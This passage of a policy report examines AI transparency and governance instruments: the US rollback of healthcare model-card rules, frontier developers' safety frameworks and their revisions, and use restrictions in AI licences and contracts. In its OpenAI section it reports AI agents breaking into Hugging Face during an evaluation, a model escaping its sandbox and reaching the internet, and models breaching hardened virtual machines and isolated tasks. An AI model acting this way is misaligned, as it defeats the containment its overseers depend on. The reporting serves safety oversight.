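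ONC's second reason was that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared and no published research showed the requirement had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. California objected that this was the same appeal to missing evidence and no reason to give up on transparency. ONC is right that no one had demonstrated a benefit, but one year is too short to expect many better purchases, let alone research on them, because a hospital may buy a tool once and keep it for years.

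The third reason was fairness to companies with certified software, which had complained that other firms could sell similar AI tools to hospitals without disclosing anything. California answered that certified products dominate the market and that certification is a mark of trust, so standards for them influence the whole industry. The complaint has some merit, since a hospital can hardly compare two tools if only one has a description. But it is as much a reason to extend the requirement to those other firms as to abolish it.

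ONC expected that removing the disclosure burden would encourage innovation, but California argued that the burden would move to hospitals. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. If a company doesn't tell all its customers in a standard description whether its tool uses them, hundreds of hospitals may have to ask separately. Large hospital groups can probably manage this, but a small rural hospital may not have anyone who knows what to ask.

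California also argued that descriptions people found hard to use should be improved. It noted that inadequate or misleading descriptions don't help hospitals, and that Texas had already settled with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.

### A voluntary card for hospitals

The strongest sign of demand in California's letter is a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and academics. About 90% of the more than 150 members who responded in March 2025 rated transparency in AI as important. They particularly supported publishing a model's limitations and risks, and tests for bias in real-world use. People who join such a coalition probably care about transparency already, and calling it important in a survey doesn't commit them to anything.

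The coalition also introduced its own model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, UMass Memorial and the University of Texas system. This took more effort than answering a survey, and it suggests that some large buyers want a standard description even when no law requires one. But the figure measures only adoption. The letter gives no information on how fully suppliers completed the cards, or whether any hospital rejected or changed a tool after reading one.

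### The final rule

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It still dropped the model card requirements and the duty to manage risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model card requirements.

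ONC's reasons had changed little. It said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other rules already dealt with the safety of algorithms. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives this figure for the whole rule, with no separate cost for the model cards.

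Some commenters thought that ONC was looking at the wrong readers. Clinicians on a night shift have no time to study how a company validated its sepsis alert, and they usually can't choose a different one. Members of the hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees can, and they might consult a tool's description before buying it and again a year later, to compare its performance with what the supplier promised. If one committee member reads the description and rejects a poor tool, thousands of clinicians avoid having to use it, even though only one view is recorded.

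This is a convincing objection to judging the label by how many clinicians opened it, but it does not show that committees read the descriptions. ONC's original statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. A few documented examples of hospitals turning down a tool because of its attributes would have strengthened the commenters' case.

### Blank forms and unread forms

The European and American forms failed at different points, so they need different remedies. The European summaries already have motivated readers, including copyright holders, campaigners and a regulator that can impose fines. More readers would not help much while the summaries leave out the names and dates these people need. The complaint about the American forms was that nobody looked at them. If that is true, longer and more accurate descriptions could not have helped patients by informing readers, and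 it would have been better to show the information to the committees that choose the software.

The cause of the problem is less certain in the American case than in the European one. Researchers could grade the European summaries because they are public, but the American source attributes appear inside software that hospitals pay for, and nobody has published a comparable audit of what companies wrote. Clinicians may have ignored good descriptions, or the few who looked may have found vague ones and stopped looking.

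ONC's argument also leaves out the effect on the companies, which may have run extra tests to have results to report. The duty to manage risks could protect patients even if no one read the disclosures. Neither ONC's four reasons nor California's replies include evidence on whether companies tested more after January 2025. That evidence would have been at least as relevant as the number of clinicians who clicked.

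Direct checks by an authority can uncover problems that a supplier is unlikely to report on a form. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers within three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the cases that the AI did not approve. Officials learned this from the results of real decisions, and the suppliers' descriptions of their tools might never have revealed it.

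From 28 December, hospitals that want the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts. They can reuse the old federal list or the coalition's card instead of drafting new questions. But suppliers will no longer have to answer to keep their certification, so they can refuse, and each hospital will have to decide whether the answers matter enough to delay a purchase.

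## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 eleven other companies had one. The frameworks have much the same parts, though their wording differs.

A safety framework mostly contains promises about what a company will do later, whereas a model card describes an existing product. Checking a framework's accuracy therefore means checking whether the company keeps its promises. The company also decides what those promises mean and, as with a model card, can usually rewrite them without anyone else's consent.

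### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists nine shared elements under six headings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The examples here come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' policies by the nonprofit SaferAI.

- **Capability thresholds** define what a model must be able to do before the company takes extra precautions. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is unusually exact. It requires progress equal to the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, for several months. Most companies use vaguer terms, such as "meaningful uplift".
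- **Tests** show whether a model has reached a threshold. The Korean company Naver promises to test every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies commit to little or no schedule.
- **Safeguards** go with each threshold and protect against theft of the model or misuse of it. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security, down to the encryption standards. No company sets a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
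- **Stopping conditions** set out when the company would halt training or withdraw a model.
- **Internal oversight** covers who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders take the final decisions and can accept the remaining risk.
- **Revision** covers how the policy changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes for the board to approve.

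The first four headings set out a connected series of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards in place, and must stop if it can't provide them. Vagueness under one heading weakens those that follow. For example, a firm promise to stop has little force if the company has never defined the test result that would trigger it.

### From one company's policy to state law

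According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide those protections in time. (GovAI is a research institute, unrelated to the GovAI Coalition of public agencies.) OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

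That same month, governments meeting at a summit in Seoul persuaded a group of AI companies to promise their own frameworks. The companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

When Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The public commitments to governments therefore led many leading American developers to publish frameworks, but several prominent companies elsewhere still had none.

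METR's lists made it easier to see what a framework normally contains. They group excerpts from the policies by subject, so a company writing its first framework can look up how others worded each part. The lists also record how the policies differ. In the March 2025 edition, METR (2025) notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophic risks, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

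Lawmakers then adopted this type of document. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models, and companies that sign it must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, even for models they use only internally. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. GovAI considers the companies' frameworks a foundation for the European code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

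### What happened to the promise to stop

The stopping condition is the part of a framework most likely to cost a company money, so it is a good place to see what the later versions kept. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Stelling and colleagues describe what three other companies had promised by 2025:

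| Company | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" when a model reaches a Critical threshold | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Applies only to risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

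OpenAI's framework keeps most of the original idea. Meta's version does not apply if another company's model already makes the same attack possible. xAI's version says only that the company "may" shut down a system, so it commits the company to nothing. None of the three is as strict as the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for dangers that competitors also create.

Exceptions based on competitors' behavior were spreading among developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework. The industry's Frontier Model Forum defends this approach because fixed thresholds could put careful companies at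 a disadvantage. However, under these clauses, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both frameworks became less specific. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", but the revised version says only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind changed the definition of one threshold from doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

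Neither company gave a clear reason for the changes. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may simplify its public text while improving its practice. The changes therefore don't prove that either company became less careful, though they make it harder for outsiders to tell.

### Scoring the text

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One researcher gave the initial scores for each criterion, and two others reviewed them all. They gave firm commitments higher scores than discretionary ones. The last column of the table combines the highest score any company received on each criterion, so it shows the score a company could reach by adopting its competitors' strongest clauses.

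| Area | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. Scores were low partly because the frameworks were measured against nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between the median and the combined score is more informative. It is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established arrangements such as internal audit and board risk committees. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit. Copying would help less with setting limits on risk, because even the best available clauses are weak.

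A company could score triple the median by copying other companies' clauses into its framework without changing anything it does. The study measures how fully the frameworks meet its criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies keep their promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. These companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easy to promise precautions for dangerous models they are not about to build.

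The scale also hides important differences. The three stopping promises in the earlier table and Anthropic's all received 50%, although xAI's is much weaker than OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on what scorers include. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

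This was SaferAI's second assessment. The first, in 2024, had also covered model documentation and research papers. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned the top score.

Few studies compare developers' commitments with their conduct, but Stelling and colleagues report one case. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but as a result, a model already on the market no longer exceeded a limit in xAI's own policy.

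### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic removed the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

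The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models that could greatly accelerate research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

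The policy doesn't require a delay in the case between those two situations, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The second condition is hard to meet because it covers every competitor. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong protections, the chance that all five had them would be about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence of those protections, which competitors may not publish.

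A reasonable argument for the change is that a promise a company doesn't intend to keep can mislead governments into thinking they don't need to act. Anthropic also published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. It added a public roadmap of safety goals and committed to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months.

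The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when Anthropic now says it can't commit to one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now think developers' safety promises are worthless. The argument that aspirations improve practice is also weaker if a policy's text can change this easily. An engineer who wants more time for testing can no longer point to an unconditional promise to pause.

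In this revision, Anthropic rewrote the document to fit what it expected to do, as it had in 2024. That year, it turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a "checkpoint" for further tests, because it had decided that such abilities would not require the stronger protections. Revisions also became more frequent. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026, and another took effect in July.

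### A threshold that moved as the company approached it

The risk reports required by the new policy have been informative. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the second, a 186-page document. In it, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. It also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

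The policy requires Anthropic to report cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description of them. This requirement probably led Anthropic to disclose the gap, since a company whose template had no heading for such cases could more easily have kept quiet. However, the promise of strong classifiers had not prevented the gap.

The same report covered a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's statements about it changed over nine months:

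| Date in 2026 | Document | Definition or finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | Policy, version 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July | Revised policy | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| August | Public risk report | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
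| 2 November | Filing for a share sale | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The July definition, summarised by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concerns the company's overall pace rather than one model's abilities. It counts expected progress as well as observed progress. In the second filing, Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card and the filing can therefore both be true.

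METR had read a private version of the August report that was less certain than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

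The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. When the measurement is this rough, the company's choice of wording determines which side of even a sharp threshold it is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic had crossed it.

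METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had let it see the private figures. METR's reviews had already had some effect. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Template documents need this kind of exchange, in which an expert reader finds a weakness and the author responds.

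But Anthropic still controlled much of what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also veto publication of an earlier review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote that review for METR, report that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

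The framework did not slow the acceleration and was not designed to. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold calls for measures such as ambitious security projects, close monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but it requires a delay only in the two situations described earlier. The framework mainly gave Anthropic a question it had to answer publicly and METR a figure to check.

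Even so, Anthropic's clearest statements about the threshold came in investor filings. Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead people who buy their shares, so securities law may have done as much as the safety policy to prompt the admission. METR's report, published five days before the second filing, may also have contributed.

### OpenAI pauses training

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. AI agents in one of the company's security evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for hacking.

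OpenAI's slowdown is the best evidence from the AI field that a framework can influence a costly decision. OpenAI had promised to halt development at a Critical threshold, and it slowed down when it had only preliminary evidence of having reached one. But its agents had just attacked another business, which would have put it under pressure to act even without a framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the slowdown as a response to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Both reasons for slowing down arose within a few weeks, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

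The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, had a clearer cause. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This incident, rather than a test result that crossed a threshold, triggered the pause.

Such incidents exposed an existing weakness in the frameworks. In the SaferAI study, measures against losing control of a model scored lowest of all the safeguards, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. Nine of the twelve also scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not yet identified.

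OpenAI began writing the missing rules during the second pause. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

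Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers were changing how they contained models. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI reports that it had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these faults took technical work that a company could not have copied from another company's policy. By November, OpenAI had set out separate controls for research, use by its own staff and public release.

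In this case the document recorded a practice that already existed. The record can still be valuable, because other developers can learn from it without having the same accident. If they copy it, though, they will face the usual problem that the headings of a safety case are much easier to reproduce than the tests behind it.

### A floor, or a test that each company sets for itself

Lawmakers can use the shared form of developers' safety frameworks as a model for legislation. Before 2023, a legislator who wanted to regulate catastrophic risks from AI had no example of what a developer could promise. By the time California passed SB 53, the largest developers had published frameworks with similar parts, which made it difficult for them to argue that writing one was impractical. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that adopts a demanding clause provides evidence that others could do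 the same.

On a less favourable reading, SB 53 mostly holds companies to rules they write themselves. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. A developer that promises outside tests violates its framework if it skips them, but a developer that says only that it "may" arrange them does not. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments. It also allows them to change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and explain any major change within 30 days.

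The fine is also small compared with the cost of keeping some promises. If delaying a model would cost a company $50 million, a $1 million fine for a single violation would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the company was certain to be caught. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which might matter more than the fine.

Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older, better-known policy. Version 3.0 of that policy leaves legal requirements, such as those of SB 53, to other documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Readers who want to know what California can enforce may therefore need to read other documents too.

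The European code leaves companies less freedom because it specifies what a framework must contain. Lawmakers could go further and require every frontier developer to adopt the strongest stopping condition that any of them has published. This requirement would answer Anthropic's objection to its old promise, since the company would no longer have to pause alone. Anthropic argues that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

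## Use restrictions in licences and commercial contracts

An acceptable use policy lists banned uses of a developer's models. It applies to the people who use the models, whereas a safety framework applies to the developer. The developer makes the policy binding by including it in a contract or licence, so one company's text can reach thousands of businesses that had no part in writing it.

### One ban on its way to the user

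Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking a person's movements or online activities without their consent. Suppose a software company builds a product for landlords on Anthropic's model Claude, and a landlord uses it to record when a tenant comes and goes. The ban applies to the landlord only through two contracts, Anthropic's with the company and the company's with the landlord.

The first contract is between Anthropic and the software company. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow the company and its users to use Claude only in line with the policy. Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), an older contract for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service, required them to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their own customers complied. This is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on others. The second contract is between the software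 company and the landlord, who probably accepts it by clicking a button.

| Step | Who could detect the tracking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's monitoring software and safeguards staff | Warn the user, or limit, suspend or end access |
| Anthropic's contract with the software company | The company, from its records or a complaint; Anthropic, if it can see enough | Suspend the company's access; make it cover claims against Anthropic |
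| The company's terms for the landlord | The company | Close the landlord's account, if its terms allow this |

The remedies in the second row come from clauses reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Anthropic may suspend a business customer's entire service because of one user's violation. If someone sues Anthropic over that violation, the customer must defend the case and pay any damages. The customer therefore has a strong reason to watch its users, but only if it expects Anthropic or a court to find out about violations.

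Anthropic may not be able to detect a landlord using Claude to track a tenant. Under the 2024 cloud terms, it received data on how much a customer used Claude but not on what the customer wrote, and a landlord's requests would hardly stand out by volume. The tenant has the most reason to complain, but may never learn of the tracking and has no contract with any of the companies.

### What the supplier promises in return

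Standard terms usually place far more duties on the user than on the supplier. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues examined the consumer terms of six AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people read each set of terms, and a third helped them resolve any disagreements.

All six services came with no assurance about accuracy or performance, even for paying customers. Their terms let the company change the service without notice and made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced, although users can't see or control how the model works. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no company explained which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination.

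Some terms could also make safety problems harder to discover. Five of the six banned reverse engineering and "jailbreaking" (getting around a model's safeguards), although outside researchers often need to jailbreak a model to test its safeguards. Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it.

Pandit and colleagues left out contracts for businesses. A large buyer may be able to negotiate a warranty, a higher limit on the supplier's liability, or a right to audit the supplier's records. The published terms are better evidence of what suppliers offer customers who don't negotiate, such as most individuals and probably many small firms.

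### What developers ban

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers were American, and 12 had publicly released the weights of their main model. Klyman read each policy line by line and found 127 different banned uses.

All 30 policies banned illegal content, but they otherwise varied widely. Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127 uses, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child abuse material in 21, and weapons and surveillance in only 7 each. A general ban on illegal content covers some of what the shorter policies leave out, but not harmful uses that are legal.

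Klyman measured the overlap between two policies as the share of the 127 uses that both banned or neither mentioned. By this measure, policies from BigCode, BigScience and Databricks were more than 90% alike, and they share much standard wording. But two short policies will score highly whichever uses they ban. The Technology Innovation Institute named 6 uses and the American company Together named 7. Even if the two lists had nothing in common, the policies would match on 114 of the 127 uses, or 90%.

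Developers of open models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 versus 20). Klyman suggests that open developers often adopt a ready-made licence with a long list of bans, and that adding a ban has little downside for them because they can't enforce it against individual users. Some bans are very broad. Meta's policy for Llama 2, for instance, banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that present a risk of death or injury, which could plausibly cover a harmless robotics project.

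*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies of five large developers in November 2025, when they still differed. A dash means the paper found no specific section on the subject.

| Banned use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangering children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking computer systems | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
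| Spreading misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Surveillance, policing or censorship | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

These categories are broader than Klyman's, so the two studies can't show whether policies became stricter. The table has a dash for Google under surveillance, but Davidson and colleagues mention that the company bans tracking people without their consent.

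Companies have meanwhile launched products in areas where their terms are cautious. OpenAI's terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health. Davidson and colleagues consider the launch somewhat inconsistent with the terms. OpenAI could reply that giving people information is different from diagnosing them, but many users will find it hard to tell the difference.

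Exceptions have also become more formal. Klyman reported that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its policy. By November 2026, Anthropic was inviting security and life science professionals to apply for looser safeguards. It could also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judged the remaining protections adequate.

### How much enforcement the public can see

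Klyman found little public information on enforcement in 2024. Ten of the 14 developers that had prepared transparency reports gave some general details, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Its products have so many users that some almost certainly broke the policy, though Google may have closed accounts under its other rules. Klyman reports no case in which a developer sued a user over a banned use.

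OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned, for example for hacking or covert influence campaigns. These reports show that the companies sometimes enforce their policies, but not what share of violations they catch.

A developer can fail to stop a banned use even when it is easy to detect, and its terms can then do more to assign blame than to prevent harm. In the weeks after 25 December 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children, according to Davidson and colleagues. xAI's terms banned endangering children, and the company had said it would suspend offenders. xAI runs Grok as an online service, so it could notice misuse much more easily than the developer of a downloadable model could. Pandit and colleagues report that X, the social network where people used Grok, responded by repeating that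 users alone were responsible for what Grok produced.

There are reasons not to enforce every ban strictly. Close monitoring intrudes on users' privacy, and strictly enforced bans on drug-related content can block charities that help people use drugs more safely. Klyman also expects companies to comply more readily than individuals, because companies worry about lawsuits. If so, a policy can change some behaviour without much enforcement, though nobody has measured how large this effect is.

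### Licences that restrict how people use a model

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see what they do or cut them off. Some developers therefore use the licence to restrict how the model is used. A responsible AI licence lets people use, change and share a model if they avoid a list of banned uses. It typically also requires them to pass these conditions on to anyone they share the model with. The BigScience research project used such a licence for its language model BLOOM. The image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma also have licences or policies that restrict use.

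These licences spread quickly at first. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the licences' share of models rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. In the paper's own count of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the share was 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. Both percentages must refer to the roughly 650,000 models that had any licence, so about 79,000 models had use restrictions, less than 5% of all the models counted.

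Use restrictions are more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that, in January 2026, the cards for 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models mentioned an acceptable use policy. Another 19.2% were Qwen models, whose developer, Alibaba, has a usage policy but doesn't mention it in the cards or licences. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives people broad permission to use them, so a user who has read only the licence would have no reason to think any use was prohibited.

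McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that assembles a licence from standard clauses. Ten clauses were compulsory and 15 were optional. In 14 months, people created 308 licences, and they chose clauses on disinformation far more often than those on warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues think users considered a text generator unlikely to cause physical harm. When a drafter makes a clause optional, therefore, many people will leave it out.

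### How the restrictions get lost

People often modify a model and publish the result under a new licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 modified models with the models they came from and found that 14.98% had a different licence. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. When developers changed it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that contain none of its restrictions.

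Far more of the terms disappear when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence. Under the researchers' rules, 35.5% of all uses of a model in a project broke the model's terms.

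This second figure, 35.5%, depends heavily on those rules. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. They argue that the older tables miss restrictions specific to AI, which is a good reason to prefer their own. But a project may use a different licence for its own code as long as it includes the model's terms. Some projects may also download the model from Hugging Face when they run, rather than distributing a copy. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence of missing licence documents than of unlawful copying.

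Developers might drop the terms to escape them, or because they never think about them. Permissive licences offer a comparison, because they require little more than keeping the licence text and the author's copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that even when a model came with both, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Keeping it takes almost no effort, so neglect probably explains much of the loss.

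Software design seems to contribute. On GitHub, where projects conventionally include a licence file, 74.2% of applications had complete paperwork for their own licence. On Hugging Face, where a developer can state a licence with a short label, 3.2% of models did. Hugging Face could reduce the loss by copying the original licence into every modified version and warning developers who try to replace it.

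Restoring the text would not show whether anyone obeys it. The 2025 study includes a tool that could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications by recommending a different licence. A developer who follows the recommendation has corrected the licence, but may still use the model for surveillance. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting such breaches are severely lacking. They suggest "fingerprints" that identify a model and hidden marks in its output, although these would more easily show which model someone used than whether the purpose was allowed.

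The developer's legal position is also uncertain. Most of these licences rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Even if it does, someone who gets the model after it has been copied several times may never have seen the restriction. Both the chance of a breach being discovered and the likely penalty would be low, so the people most likely to cause deliberate harm have little reason to comply.

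### When the Pentagon refused the restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows what can happen when a customer is more powerful than the developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts how the two sides later fell out over the contract's limits on use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

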